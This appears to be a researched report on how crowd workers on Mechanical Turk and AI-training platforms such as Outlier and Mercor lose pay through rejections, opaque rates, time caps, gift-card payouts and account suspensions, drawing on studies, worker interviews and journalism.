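Requesters on Mechanical Turk approved most work. Of about 1.03 million tasks with a known outcome in Hara and colleagues' logs, requesters rejected 6,306, or 0.6%. Workers spent 240 hours on these rejected tasks and 45,778 hours on tasks they returned. Krista Pawloski told Computer Weekly that she had about 140 rejections in nearly a million tasks (*Amazon Mechanical Turk workers suspended without explanation*, 2024).

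The 0.6% rate may be slightly off, because the plugin recorded an outcome for only 29.6% of tasks, but even a rate several times as high would cost workers little in direct pay. Rejections cluster, however, which the average does not show. AI Insights alone rejected more than eleven times as many tasks as those logs recorded as rejected over more than two years. Rejecting a small share of tasks can also affect a large share of people. Toxtli and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 30% of gig workers, including those on other kinds of platform, said they had at some time gone unpaid for work.

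The greater harm is to the worker's approval rate. A worker with 5,000 submissions and the average share of rejections has 30 rejections and an approval rate of 99.4%. If a bad requester then rejects a batch of 131 tasks, worth $1.31 in total, the rate falls to 96.9%. To get back to 99%, the worker needs 10,969 approvals in a row. At 41 seconds per task, the median in Hara and colleagues' logs, this would take about 125 hours. The worker would earn something in those hours, but only from tasks open to people with a lowered approval rate.

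Workers quoted in Turkopticon's 2023 report describe much the same thing. One had 57 rejections from a single requester, fell to a 96% approval rate, and believed it would take another 5,000 tasks to return to 99%. If those were the worker's only rejections, the number is about 4,300. Another, who had joined the day before and had eight rejections, expected to need 7,000 or 8,000 approvals. Reaching 99% would take 792, which is still a lot of work for a beginner.

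It is less certain how many tasks a lower approval rate made unavailable. Kauffman and her co-author write that most requesters required a rate of at least 99%. In Hara and colleagues' older logs, only 38% of tasks had any approval-rate requirement, and some of those requirements were lower, such as 95%. A worker at 96.9% could therefore have kept working, but with fewer tasks to choose from.

Workers could also lose pay by trying to avoid rejection. Hara and colleagues suggest that workers may have returned tasks they had doubts about instead of submitting them, which would keep the rejection rate low but increase unpaid time. McInnis and colleagues found that workers avoided new requesters. This protected workers, but honest new requesters might wait longer for results.

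### Why requesters want the right to refuse

A requester who could not reject work would have to pay people who did not do it. Someone who clicked the first option on 500 images at five cents each would collect $25 for answers that are worthless, or harmful if they end up in a training set. Workers largely accept that requesters need the power to reject. Those who wrote to McInnis and colleagues thought it fair to reject work by people who had ignored the directions or were trying to cheat, and Turkopticon's petition says that workers believe in rejections because some workers are bad.

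Approval rates also seem to be useful to requesters, who would probably get worse data if they ignored them. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* compared workers with different records on the document-marking task. Fewer than a quarter of those with approval rates below 99% reached the standard for a good effort, while workers above 99% did better, especially if they had completed many tasks. Each group had at most 15 people, but workers below 99% also did badly on the sentiment task.

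The alternatives to withholding pay cost money. A requester can pay everyone and discard the worst quarter of the answers, but this raises the price of each usable answer by a third. A cheaper method is to pay everyone for a short trial task and invite only those who do it well to the main job. A careless worker is then paid only for the trial, and nobody's rating drops because of a misunderstanding. This works best for large projects, where the trial is a small share of the total cost.

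Requesters therefore have a good case for refusing to pay for work that shows no effort, but a much weaker one when the worker made an honest mistake or the task was broken. Their case is weakest when they keep the answers, because they should have little use for work that is too poor to pay for. McInnis and colleagues propose returning rejected work so that the worker can fix it.

### Leaving a distressing task

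A worker who returned a HIT for any reason was not paid for the time already spent on it. This rule is hard to defend when the material is disturbing. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review essay, Kauffman recalls accepting an image annotation HIT and finding graphic depictions of suicide, without warning. A worker in that position had to keep looking at the images to be paid.

One remedy is to warn workers before they start. In *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) held hour-long individual sessions with 15 task designers, 11 crowd workers and three platform representatives, and asked them to propose and criticise different kinds of warning. The options for workers ranged from no way to opt out to filters for particular content, such as cyberbullying. Workers wanted clear and specific warnings, but task designers could worry that the details would put people off.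 The platforms wanted to protect workers while interfering as little as possible.

Prolific already lets researchers mark a study as sensitive, and Mechanical Turk let requesters restrict tasks to people with an adult-content qualification. About 12% of the tasks in Hara and colleagues' logs had that restriction. But workers can learn very little from the label "adult content" about what they will see, and a requester with 10,000 unsorted images may not know what is in them either.

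Partial pay would help when the warning fails. Someone who stopped a quarter of the way through a $2 task could receive 50 cents instead of nothing. Requesters would also have a reason to write better warnings, since they would pay for each person who started unprepared and left. People could open one task after another, claim to be upset and collect the money, but requesters could reduce this risk by paying only for completed parts and limiting how often one person could claim.

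Partial pay would help workers much less on one-cent image tasks. A worker who skips one image loses at most a cent, but a worker who cannot face the rest of the batch loses all the income they expected from the remaining images, and partial pay for one image would hardly make up for that.

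## Why can workers not tell in advance what they will earn?

Unpaid time often surprises workers, usually because of pay opacity, which means they cannot know in advance, or check afterwards, what the work pays and why. If they knew that a task would take twice as long as advertised, or that the requester would reject the answer, they could skip it.

### A $1 task that pays $4.50 an hour

Take a task that pays $1 and that the requester advertises as five minutes' work. At that speed a worker finishes twelve in an hour and earns $12. If the task really takes twelve minutes, the worker finishes only five and earns $5. If the requester also has a 10% chance of rejecting each answer, the worker can expect $4.50:

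expected hourly pay = price × chance of payment × (60 ÷ minutes per task) = $1 × 0.9 × 5 = $4.50

Most of the shortfall in pay comes from the wrong time estimate. If the task had taken the estimated five minutes, the same risk of rejection would have lowered the pay only to $10.80. The calculation leaves out search time and the effect of rejections on the worker's approval rate.

Actual pay can differ greatly from $4.50 an hour, depending on how the requester rejects work. If rejections are random, someone who does 50 of these tasks in ten hours will probably have about five rejected and earn around $45. But some requesters reject whole batches, as AI Insights did on Mechanical Turk. If this requester approves or rejects all 50 tasks together, the worker has a 90% chance of earning $50 and a 10% chance of earning nothing. The expected pay is $45 in both cases, but workers can budget much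 more easily when rejections are scattered.

The worker knows for certain only the price offered for the task. The requester can time a trial run before posting it, and once a few dozen people have finished the task, the platform can see how long they took and how many got paid.

### Before the work starts

Fairwork, a University of Oxford research project that sets standards for platforms, asks those that pay by the piece to give workers, before they accept a task, a reasonable estimate of how long it will take. These estimates help only if they are realistic, and in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey of US data workers, more than half of those who received an estimated time felt it was often too short to do the task accurately.

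Sometimes workers do not even know the rate in advance. Alignerr, a platform for AI trainers, explains in *Why is the pay rate not visible* that some projects show the rate only after a worker is selected, and that a few pay nothing during their evaluation phase. Withholding the rate seems generally unnecessary, since HumanSignal, another annotation company, promises in *Pay rates & compensation* always to disclose it before a worker accepts a project.

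Workers may also know a task's price but not what they must do to receive it. Alignerr distinguishes "pay-per-task" projects, which pay for each task that completes review, from "pay-per-accepted-task" projects, which pay only if reviewers also accept the task. If ten $5 tasks complete review and reviewers accept eight, the worker gets $50 on a pay-per-task project and $40 on a pay-per-accepted-task project.

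KayaTasks' *How is the pay amount determined?* gives the formula for pay as a base rate multiplied by the number of annotations, but workers get nothing if their accuracy falls below "an acceptable level", which the company does not define there. Someone drawing boxes around cars can therefore calculate what a task pays but can't tell how likely they are to receive the money.

The journalists Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers interviewed more than 50 workers at Outlier and its competitors for AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. Outlier gave its clients and projects code names such as Cabbage Patch and Jellyfish Rubrics, and one worker said that the company strictly forbade workers to discuss their suspicions about them. On Mechanical Turk, workers could at least look up a requester's name to see how that requester had treated others.

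One interviewee, a British student called John, started at $15 an hour. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, which reduces $15 an hour to $11.25. He spent two hours preparing for a project that never took place. Some of Outlier's British job advertisements warned that "lower rates may apply" to onboarding and overtime, but AlgorithmWatch found one that did not mention that the onboarding rate could be zero.

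### When the time runs out

Outlier's time caps also put workers' pay at risk after they have started a task. Workers told AlgorithmWatch that if they ran out of time, they could abandon the task and stop earning, or continue at a reduced rate. On some projects, they said, those who continued risked getting nothing when the overtime ended. A teacher with a PhD spent two hours reworking a document in which the system had flagged two problems. The teacher fixed one but could not find the other before the timer stopped, and faced getting no pay.

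Suppose a task pays $15 for the first hour and half that rate for up to an hour of overtime. A worker who finishes in an hour earns $15, one who needs 90 minutes earns $18.75, or $12.50 an hour, and one who still hasn't finished after two hours earns nothing. A worker who hasn't finished after the first hour has to guess whether the rest will take ten minutes or seventy. A worker who knew how long others had needed could make a better guess, or could have declined the task.

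When AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier about accusations of wage theft, the company replied but did not answer the specific questions. Outlier's guide for workers says the company clearly states the exact pay for a project before they begin. The accusations and the guide could both be accurate, since a worker can know the hourly rate without knowing how much of their time will be paid.

The method of payment can also change partway through a project. Mercor tells workers that a project may switch from hourly pay to pay per task, or the other way round. It says this is "not a rate cut", that it announces the change and updates the contract, and that work already done is paid under the old terms. But after a switch to pay per task, workers earn less per hour the longer each task takes. If Mercor replaced $20 an hour with $10 a task, expecting each to take half an hour, a worker who needed 45 minutes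 per task would earn $13.33 an hour.

### After the work is done

Workers may see exactly how much they received without being able to tell why. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026) reports that some apps in India's gig economy show earnings in real time, yet many interviewees found the breakdown of their pay difficult or impossible to understand. The research covers app-based workers, including drivers, but not annotators specifically. One person thought competition would enforce some transparency, because workers would leave a platform that did not pay clearly. However, workers would need comparable pay figures before they joined to avoid a disappointing week, rather than leave after one.

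In annotation, even hourly pay can be reduced after the work is done. Mercor reviews logged hours every week and may deduct time when screenshots show no activity, when a worker seems to have left the timer running, or when the work falls outside the project. It publishes these grounds and lets workers dispute deductions, which is considerably better than an unexplained shortfall. But workers still cannot be sure, when they log their hours, how many will be paid.

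Mercor calls decisions to remove workers from a project "conclusive" and says its support staff cannot overturn them, though workers may ask their project lead for context. It promises to pay for approved and verified work done before the contract ended, but says workers can lose related payments for serious policy violations.

An Outlier worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that they had earned roughly $20 to $30 from about three days of comparing AI answers when Outlier emailed to say they had breached its policy. Outlier suspended the account and paid nothing, and the worker got no proper response to questions. Outlier may have had good evidence of a breach, but a worker who does not know the accusation cannot respond to it, and other workers cannot learn what to avoid.

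### Different rates for different people and projects

One worker's pay is not necessarily a guide to another's, even on the same platform. Outlier gives a range of $10 to $50 an hour and says rates depend on expertise, project and location. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports that companies such as Outlier pay what is customary in each country, so contractors in Europe and the United States earn far more than those in poorer countries. *Why is my payments lower than expected?* (2024), from the platform Soul AI, also lists location as a factor in pay.

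Pay can also depend on what the worker asks for. The annotation company iMerit says in *Rate Determination* that it considers both the rate the worker requested when joining and the rate the client has set for the project. A newcomer who does not know the going rate could therefore ask for too little. iMerit may later offer the worker other projects at different rates, and the worker can decline them.

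It is harder for workers to decline a lower-paid project when a better-paid one has just ended. On 11 November 2025, Mercor told thousands of contractors that it was ending its Musen project because of "project scope changes", according to *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025). Musen, a project for Meta, had paid $21 an hour. Mercor soon offered the contractors work on another project, Nova, at $16 an hour. Futurism's *Short Changed* describes the two projects as extremely similar. In its offer email, Mercor justified the lower rate by promising steadier work and higher caps on weekly hours.

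Workers could make up for the lower rate by working more hours, but a Nova worker would need more than 26 hours to earn the $420 that 20 hours on Musen paid. A higher cap allows more hours but doesn't guarantee them.

Several contractors said they had recently heard that Musen would continue until the end of the year. *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reports that a Mercor spokesperson called the information "inaccurate" but would not say which details were wrong, and that the company emphasised that its work was temporary and project-based. According to Mercor's help pages, pay rates stay fixed throughout a project. This protects workers from mid-project pay cuts, but not from having their project replaced by one that pays less.

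According to Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*, Outlier's workers also reported pay cuts and less work after Meta invested $14 billion in Scale AI and major clients, including OpenAI and Google, paused their work with Scale. Workers could not have predicted these changes from the pay rules.

### A known rate and no hours

Pay can be unpredictable even when workers know the rate. Uber, which now also hires people to train AI for clients, recruited one worker for a job at $150 an hour. The worker never received any hours, and in December 2025 Uber emailed to say that the project had ended. This account comes from *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling* (Bitter, 2026), which is based on interviews with current and former Uber contractors, who said the job paid more per hour than similar work they had done before.

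Uber told two contractors to expect 20 to 40 hours a week, with management deciding the number. Some contractors got close to full-time hours while others got none and had to check again the following week. Uber dismissed one contractor about a week after the job began, in an email that gave no reason. Uber and Google did not respond to Bitter's requests for comment.

*I Work in Hollywood* describes a similar project, which was supposed to provide 20 hours a week for two months. It provided 10 hours a week for two weeks, about an eighth of the expected work, and then ended one morning without notice. In the same essay, Mercor describes its contractors as free to "choose when and how much to work". Outlier's *Frequently asked questions* says that workers have no minimum hours and don't have to accept every project. Workers value this freedom, but they cannot choose to work more than the platform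 offers.

When Mercor pauses a project, it sets everyone's weekly cap to zero hours. It discloses this rule publicly but says that pauses have no set length, so workers still cannot predict their income.

On Outlier, workers call the same situation an "empty queue". One worker in Portugal told AlgorithmWatch that emails announcing new tasks arrived at about 1 a.m. and the tasks were gone by morning. Others stayed up all night to get them. A queue can be empty because the client has sent no more material, because the worker has failed a test, or because reviewers have not yet checked a newcomer's first tasks. Unless the platform gives the reason, the worker cannot tell whether to wait, practise or look for another job.

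Software that allocates tasks can make the shortage uneven. *Minority Reports* (2025) tested a method that saves money by cancelling annotation assignments that seem unnecessary. Cutting 14% of assignments took work from 68 of the 87 workers. Cutting 35% affected the same 68 people, and nine of them lost more than half their work. The study analysed only one method, so it doesn't show how often platforms do this, but a modest overall saving could mean a sharp loss for a few people, who might mistake it for a general fall in demand.

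Preliminary findings in *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) suggest that newer workers may fare worse. Taking a break can also reduce earnings. For *'Ghostcrafting AI'* (2025), Rahman and Sultana interviewed 34 people in Bangladesh's platform industry, 15 of whom did data annotation. Participants described algorithms that made workers less visible to clients after a period of inactivity or a drop in ratings. Most participants used general freelancing sites such as Upwork, so this may be less true of specialised annotation platforms. But the journalist Josh Dzieza, in an article for The Verge excerpted by Longreads, writes that success in AI training depends partly on "each platform’s unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics".

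### How much do platforms need to hide?

Platforms have a problem with fraud, and paying workers differently by country contributes to it. If an account in Germany earns much more than one in Kenya, people in Kenya have a reason to buy a German account. AlgorithmWatch found a black market in European accounts for AI training. Some of the workers Rahman and Sultana met in Bangladesh posed as Americans, using borrowed identity documents and software that disguised their location. If a platform published exactly how it detects such accounts, it would help the people using them avoid detection.

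AI companies may also want secrecy so that competitors don't learn which abilities they are working on or how much data they are buying. Mercor cites client confidentiality as one reason it may not fully explain why an offer was withdrawn.

These reasons cover only some of what workers want to know:

| Information | Would it help cheats? | Would it expose the client? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, onboarding and overtime rates | No | No |
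| Usual time per task | Slightly, on hourly projects | No |
| Share of submitted work that goes unpaid | No | No |
| Rule that a suspended worker broke | Slightly | No |
| Signals that trigger a fraud check | Yes | No |
| Amount of work expected next month | No | Possibly |
| Client's name | No | Yes |

If a platform published how long tasks usually take, someone on hourly pay could use those times to pad a timesheet without standing out, but the platform could still compare the hours with the work. Telling suspended workers which rule the platform thinks they broke would give cheats a little information about what went wrong. But a platform can say that it suspended an account for sharing a login without revealing how it found out, and an innocent worker would then know what to contest.

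Client confidentiality is a weak reason for withholding most explanations. Mercor already publishes a list of possible grounds for revoking an offer, including failed background checks, changed requirements and conflicting assignments. Telling a worker which of these applied would rarely identify the client. Code names could make disclosure easier, since Outlier could publish the median time and the share of unpaid tasks for a code-named project such as Jellyfish Rubrics without naming the client.

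Giving reasons takes staff time and invites arguments, which may explain some of the silence better than secrecy does. Future workloads are harder to disclose, because clients can change their plans and the platform may not know how much work is coming. It could still tell applicants how many people share a project and how many paid hours the median worker received the week before. This wouldn't guarantee anyone the same hours, but applicants could see when a project offering $150 an hour had no work.

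## How did Mechanical Turk workers get their earnings out, and what went wrong?

When a requester approved a task on Mechanical Turk, the reward went into the worker's balance on the site. Converting that balance into money or credit the worker could spend was called payout. Americans could transfer their earnings to a bank account. Many workers elsewhere could get only Amazon.com gift-card credit and had to find their own way of turning it into cash. Workers in any country could lose access to their earnings if Amazon suspended their account.

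### Payout routes by country

In the site's first years, workers could transfer their earnings to a US bank account or take an Amazon gift certificate. On 4 May 2007, Amazon announced that workers in India could choose to receive rupees. According to Oneindia's *Amazon Mechanical Turk announces Rupee payment option* (2007), the site's director, Peter Cohen, hoped to see "lots of people in India" join. *Serf and Turf* (2011), a study of paid spam on crowd-work sites, notes that the rupees came by cheque.

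Workers in most other countries had to take the gift certificate. One of them, apparently writing from near Hamburg, complained in December 2007 in the comments under Ask Bob Rankin's *Mechanical Turk*, a technology advice column. Amazon's customer service had told the worker that earnings could go only to a US checking account or a gift certificate. The worker said that the certificate did not cover music downloads, that shipping would use up much of a balance of $20 or less, and that foreign workers learned this only from the fine print.

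This account comes from one anonymous person, though later research describes the same rule. Not everyone minded the rule. A Canadian who commented on the column in 2009 would have liked a cheque but thought gift certificates were a fair alternative, because the work was only meant to pay for DVDs, books and electronics.

*Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (2018), citing 2016 information from Amazon, still describes gift cards as the only form of payment for workers outside the United States and India.

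Amazon later allowed "eligible" international workers to transfer earnings to a US bank account. Few people abroad have one, so Amazon suggested using a payment company such as Hyperwallet, which would receive the dollars and send them to the worker's bank in local currency. Amazon did not explain in its FAQs what made a worker eligible, only that instructions would appear on the worker's earnings page when the option became available. Workers guessed that older accounts or higher earnings helped, but had no way to check.

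| Where the worker lived | Around 2007–2011 | By July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | US bank account or gift card | US bank account or gift card |
| India | Rupee cheque or gift card | Gift card, or US bank account if "eligible" |
| Other countries | Gift card | Gift card, or US bank account if "eligible" |

By July 2026 Amazon paid only in dollars or gift cards, so the rupee cheques must have ended at some point before then.

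In an undated blog post, Turkopticon recommended opening an account with Wise, a money-transfer company that gives its customers US bank details. The account was free, but Wise charged a small fee to convert the money. Turkopticon recommended this only for workers in Australia, Canada and 22 European countries, and did not list any country in Asia, Africa or Latin America.

Workers with a US bank account and a good record could not always withdraw their earnings to that account. Turkopticon's 2023 report quotes a worker outside the United States who had a US bank account and had been waiting since 2015 or 2016 for permission to withdraw money to it. This worker had an approval rate of 99.9% and more than 210,000 approved tasks.

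### Did the payout rules shape the workforce?

The payout rules probably influenced who did the work. *Serf and Turf* reports that 46.8% of workers were American and 34% were Indian, and attributes this to Amazon paying money only in those two countries. *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* gives the same explanation for their continued dominance. This explanation fits India fairly well, since Amazon had more than 100,000 workers from over 100 countries when it introduced rupee payment, and only India went on to supply a third of the workforce.

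But India also has a very large number of English speakers, and workers elsewhere had other reasons to stay away. Krystal Kauffman of Turkopticon describes some in *What I Have Learned From International Turkers* (2021). Many requesters wanted English speakers and got them by admitting only workers in the United States, often because they did not understand the qualification system or did not want to pay for more precise filters. One worker abroad got 70% of their work from a single requester. Someone in Kenya might have had few tasks available even if Amazon had paid in shillings.

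Both problems gave people abroad a reason to use an American account, which came with more tasks and bank payment. Kauffman writes that social media groups for buying and selling such accounts had existed as long as the site, and that new ones appeared whenever someone reported the old ones. She had never met a worker who had bought an account, and pointed out that Americans were selling them. Amazon spent money finding and closing these accounts. Offering bank payment more widely would have removed one reason for the trade, though the shortage of tasks abroad would have remained.

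### Schedules, tax forms and identity checks

Workers who could use a bank account still had to wait for their money. They chose to be paid every 3, 7, 14 or 30 days, and each transfer included only tasks that requesters had approved at least a day before. The total wait depended mostly on the requester. If a requester approved a task the next day and the worker was on the 3-day schedule, the transfer went out within four days of submission. If the requester took the full 30 days to approve the task and the approval came just too late for a monthly transfer, the worker waited about 60 days.

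New workers also had to be active for at least ten days from their first submission before their rewards reached their earnings balance. Amazon called this "a security requirement" without elaborating. It was probably meant to catch fake accounts before any money left the site. The delay would matter to someone who had signed up because a bill was due.

Before doing any tasks, workers had to complete an online form that Amazon called a tax information interview. Americans gave a taxpayer number. Workers abroad gave the details for a US tax form such as the W-8, which certified that they were not American taxpayers and determined how much US tax, if any, Amazon had to withhold. Anyone who did not want to sign electronically had to print the form, sign it in blue or black ink and post it to Seattle, where processing took 7 to 10 business days.

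Amazon said it needed this information to comply with US tax-reporting rules. The site did not support American citizens living abroad, who saw the message "Tax Status Not Supported" and could not work. New tax requirements could also confuse long-time workers. *Turkopticon* (Irani, 2025), a history of the group by one of its founders, mentions that organisers had to ask Amazon to clarify a form called DAC-7, named after a European Union directive on reporting income earned through platforms.

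The identity check was normally automatic and took a few minutes. In 2025, workers who failed it could upload a government ID for a person to review, and Mechanical Turk suspended their accounts if they failed that review too. By July 2026, the site's FAQs no longer mentioned an appeal and described a failed check as final.

### Turning gift-card credit into money

Workers cannot pay rent with Amazon.com credit, and the goods they buy with it may have to come from another continent. Turkopticon compared the credit to company scrip, the tokens that some mining and logging companies once gave workers to spend at the company store.

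*The Impact of Gift Card Payments on MTurk Workers* (Chávez, 2024) is the main study of the problem. Alexis Chávez, a Venezuelan, did tasks on Mechanical Turk for nearly a decade and received all his pay as gift-card credit. He was grateful for the work, which had helped him through his country's economic collapse, but had hoped the payment method would improve. To learn how others in the same situation managed, he held seven online interviews of about forty minutes each in April and May 2024, with workers from Pakistan, Colombia, the Philippines, Venezuela, Brazil, India and Kenya. All of them were being paid in gift-card credit or had been in the past.

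Chávez found that the credit did not cover workers' basic needs, so they looked for ways to exchange it for money. This cost them "a significant percentage of their wages" and took so much effort that he calls it almost a second job. The workers wanted to choose between gift cards and bank deposits. Chávez argues that this choice would also have benefited requesters and Amazon, because workers with more useful pay would do more and better work. This is plausible, but to show it he would have needed to compare workers before and after a change in payment.

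The worker with more than 210,000 approved tasks regularly looked for relatives and close friends who wanted something from Amazon.com, bought it for them with the credit, and took their money in return. A worker who is paid full price loses only time, but the amount of cash depends on what other people want to buy. For example, a worker who needs $150 for rent and buys a cousin $40 headphones this way is still $110 short.

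Workers could also sell their Amazon credit to strangers, usually at a discount. Purse.io, founded in 2014, exchanged the credit for bitcoin. In April 2015 it teamed up with Unocoin, an Indian bitcoin exchange, to let Mechanical Turk workers turn the bitcoin into rupees, according to *Unocoin Teams Up with Purse.io to Turn Mechanical Turk into Rupees* (Pick, 2015). Indian workers could already get a cheque by post, but a gift-card balance was available instantly and exchanging it through Purse.io took only about two days.

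Purse.io told shoppers they could save 20% on Amazon goods by paying in bitcoin. If that discount came entirely from the person selling the credit, a worker with $100 would get $80:

cash received = credit × (1 − discount) = $100 × (1 − 0.20) = $80

Someone earning $2 an hour would have needed 50 hours to earn the $100, so the sale would reduce their pay to $1.60 an hour, or about $1.54 if arranging it took another two hours. Any exchange fees would reduce this further, and the price of bitcoin could change during the two days. The 20% comes from a company's advertising in 2015, not from Chávez's interviewees, and discounts elsewhere may have been larger or smaller.

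Even so, a worker who lost 20% at payout lost far more than the average worker lost to rejections, which were rare on average. Hara and colleagues counted each reward at its full dollar value, so their estimate of about $2 an hour was too high for anyone who had to sell their credit at a discount.

Workers who spent the credit themselves could lose money on shipping. If a parcel costs $8 to send, shipping takes 40% of a $20 balance but only 4% of a $200 balance. It therefore made sense to save up, and the Canadian who commented in 2009 worked until there was enough to spend, then took a few months off. But workers who saved up had more to lose if Amazon closed their accounts. The worker with the 99.9% approval rate feared losing years of accumulated earnings to an unfair suspension.

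### What seven interviews can show

Chávez's interviews are good evidence that gift-card pay was still a problem in 2024 and affected people in very different economies. They also help explain the problem, because a list of payment options doesn't show how much time and money it takes to sell store credit.

Seven interviews cannot show how common the problem was or what the average worker lost. Nor can one person per country show that everybody in Kenya or Brazil had the same experience, particularly since Amazon did not explain how it decided who could use bank transfers. Chávez had joined Turkopticon in 2019 and wanted the policy changed. His experience probably helped him ask the right questions, but it may also have drawn him towards people who shared his complaint, and workers who were happy to spend their credit on books would have had less reason to give him a forty-minute interview.

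A few reports from other places suggest the same. In 2021 Kauffman listed "bank accounts, not Amazon gift cards" among the things workers everywhere wanted. A Mechanical Turk worker in Nigeria said much the same to the Oxford project Fairwork, which surveyed more than 750 platform workers in 100 countries. HRreview's *Online gig economy exposes global labour protection failures, Oxford study finds* reports that 31% of those workers had experienced non-payment and 38% had been paid late, but these figures cover many platforms, not just Mechanical Turk.

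Probably only a small share of the site's workers were affected, because most lived in the United States. But gift-card pay may have been one reason so few people elsewhere took part, in which case that small share understates its effect.

### Why did Amazon pay in gift cards?

Amazon explained its tax forms, identity checks and holding period, but its FAQs did not explain why it paid some workers only in gift cards. It may have had innocent reasons, since sending very small sums across borders is expensive and every country has its own rules about who may transfer money. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Legal & Licenses* page shows that Amazon Payments, the company's payment-processing business, handled the site's payments under licences from American states. Gift-card credit avoids most of these difficulties because no money leaves Amazon.

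These explanations were better in 2007 than in 2026. *Serf and Turf* reports that by 2011 several smaller crowd-work sites already offered a wide range of payment methods and had an international workforce. Once Hyperwallet and similar companies could receive dollars on a worker's behalf, Amazon only had to send money to a US bank account, as it did for Americans, and the other company handled the foreign bank and the currency conversion. Amazon may have excluded certain countries or workers because of worries about fraud or banking rules, but it did not say so, and workers who don't know the reason can't do anything to become eligible.

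Amazon also benefited from gift cards, because the workers' pay came back to it as sales. It still had to supply goods in exchange for the credit, so it gained only its profit on those sales and any unused credit. This must have been a trivial amount for a business of Amazon's size, so it seems more likely that the company neglected the problem than that it kept gift cards for the money.

### How a suspension froze the balance

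Workers with bank payment could also lose access to their earnings. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy* let the company withhold funds if it merely suspected that an activity broke the rules. American workers also had to register with Amazon Payments in order to work, and a problem with that account could shut them out of Mechanical Turk even if they had done nothing wrong there.

Suspended workers could not sign in to see their balance or change their payment settings. Turkopticon says Amazon kept everything, including pay for finished tasks that requesters had not yet approved. 404 Media's *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They’re Locked Out of Their Work* reports only that some suspended workers could not reach money they had already earned. Workers who had recently received a transfer would have had less to lose, which was a good reason to choose the 3-day schedule.

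Amazon described how it checked worker accounts in *Important updates on MTurk marketplace integrity, Worker identity and Requester tools*, a Mechanical Turk blog post from about the start of 2020. Software looked for suspicious activity, such as a location that did not match the worker's account, and people reviewed what it found. Amazon said investigators reviewed 99% of flagged activity within 18 hours. Suspended workers could appeal, which started a separate, high-priority investigation. Amazon admitted that it was "not perfect", but added that some of its loudest critics were people it had suspended for fraud or other abuse.

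There is a reasonable case for freezing a balance during an investigation. Some accounts were stolen, sold or run by scripts, and Amazon could not easily recover money already sent to a criminal's bank. The case gets weaker the longer the freeze lasts, and weaker still if the worker doesn't know what they are accused of.

In one case, a mother and her son both did tasks from home, so their accounts shared an internet address, which Amazon's software flagged as suspicious. The mother lost access to her account and earnings, and Amazon did not respond to her appeal until Turkopticon raised her case two weeks later. Amazon then admitted the error. Irani (2026) reports in *Algorithms of Suspicion* that Amazon said it flagged shared addresses to stop one person from answering the same research study twice, which would spoil the results.

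That worry is legitimate, but two people often share an address simply because they live together. The mother received a $10 Amazon gift card for her two lost weeks. If she had worked 20 hours a week at $6.54 an hour, the average for Americans in the ILO's 2017 survey, she would have lost about $262, and the gift card would have covered less than 4% of it.

Irani suggests that Amazon should have estimated lost wages from the worker's past earnings and added something for the distress and the time spent on the appeal. This would have been easy to calculate, since Amazon had a record of every payment. She also argues that Amazon had little reason to be careful with workers. It lost a sale when it wrongly blocked a shopper, but it had plenty of other workers and was already turning applicants away. Having to pay compensation would have made mistaken suspensions of workers cost Amazon money too.

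Indian workers who could not get an account sometimes shared one, worked on it around the clock and divided the pay. This broke the rules, and requesters who wanted one person's answers had a right to object. But when Amazon closed a shared account, its users could also lose money for tasks that requesters had already approved.

### The suspensions of 2024

Two waves of suspensions in 2024 affected American workers, many of whom had been on the site for years. On 19 February, Turkopticon began receiving an unusually high number of reports. About 30 workers had contacted the group by the time 404 Media wrote about the problem, and more may have been affected without knowing whom to contact.

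Krista Pawloski of Turkopticon, whose largest source of income was Mechanical Turk, was among those suspended. She told 404 Media that she had $200 or less in her account but could not sign in to check the exact amount. Suspended workers also could not access the information they needed for their tax returns, which were due in April. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which works with Turkopticon, raised money to help those who could not pay their bills.

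Turkopticon invited the suspended workers to a video call, and they discovered that they had all done the same task. Kauffman later told Computer Weekly that this took them half an hour, after two weeks of exchanges with Amazon. One of the organisers knew the requester who had posted the task and learned that Amazon had suspended the requester too. The shared task seems a likely cause of the suspensions, although Amazon never confirmed it.

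According to Turkopticon, Amazon responded to the 404 Media article by saying that it was looking into the suspensions and would work directly with the workers, but it did not do so. On 1 March, 11 days after the first reports, workers began to tell Turkopticon that their accounts were working again. Pawloski credits the campaign, though Amazon might have found the problem by itself. Turkopticon gives no count of the accounts restored, so the number of workers who got their balances back is unknown.

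The other, larger wave began slowly on 16 May 2024, when Amazon told some workers that it had suspended their Amazon Payments accounts and that they could not use Mechanical Turk until the accounts were "in good standing". Amazon suspended dozens more accounts at the end of August. Turkopticon put a form online on 25 August and received about 150 responses within days, and 305 by the end of the first week of September.

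The workers met again to look for a cause, but this time they found no task or bank in common and concluded that the cause was probably a glitch. They could neither work nor receive pay, but Computer Weekly reports that they could still buy things from Amazon, and Kauffman said they could use the same payment methods to do it. One worker, a 68-year-old man who relied on the site for most of his income, could not buy food or pay his rent.

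Amazon's customer service sent people back and forth between departments or told them to open a new account. Amazon's rules prohibited second accounts, and a new account had none of the qualifications the worker had earned. Two workers who followed the advice had their new accounts banned too.

Turkopticon had confirmed reinstatements in 146 of the 305 reports (48%) when Computer Weekly published its article. Amazon replied that the problem had affected "a relatively small subset" of workers and was "fully resolved", and said the reinstatement figures were wrong because it had dealt with every affected account. It also disputed when the suspensions began, but would not explain further.

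Amazon and Turkopticon could both be right about the reinstatements. Turkopticon could count only the workers who reported back, and Pawloski said that some might not know they had their accounts back because they had assumed the suspension was permanent. Some of the other 159 reports may therefore come from workers whose accounts were restored. Amazon gave no number and did not say whether everyone had received their frozen balance. It could have settled the matter by publishing how many accounts it had suspended by mistake and how many it had restored.

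Workers who eventually received all their pay could still be worse off. Kauffman described people who missed two weeks of pay, ran up late fees on their bills and had to work extra to catch up. "I'm a good worker, and they drove me away," Pawloski told Computer Weekly. She found other sources of income and did hardly any tasks on the site afterwards.

### Getting paid after the closure

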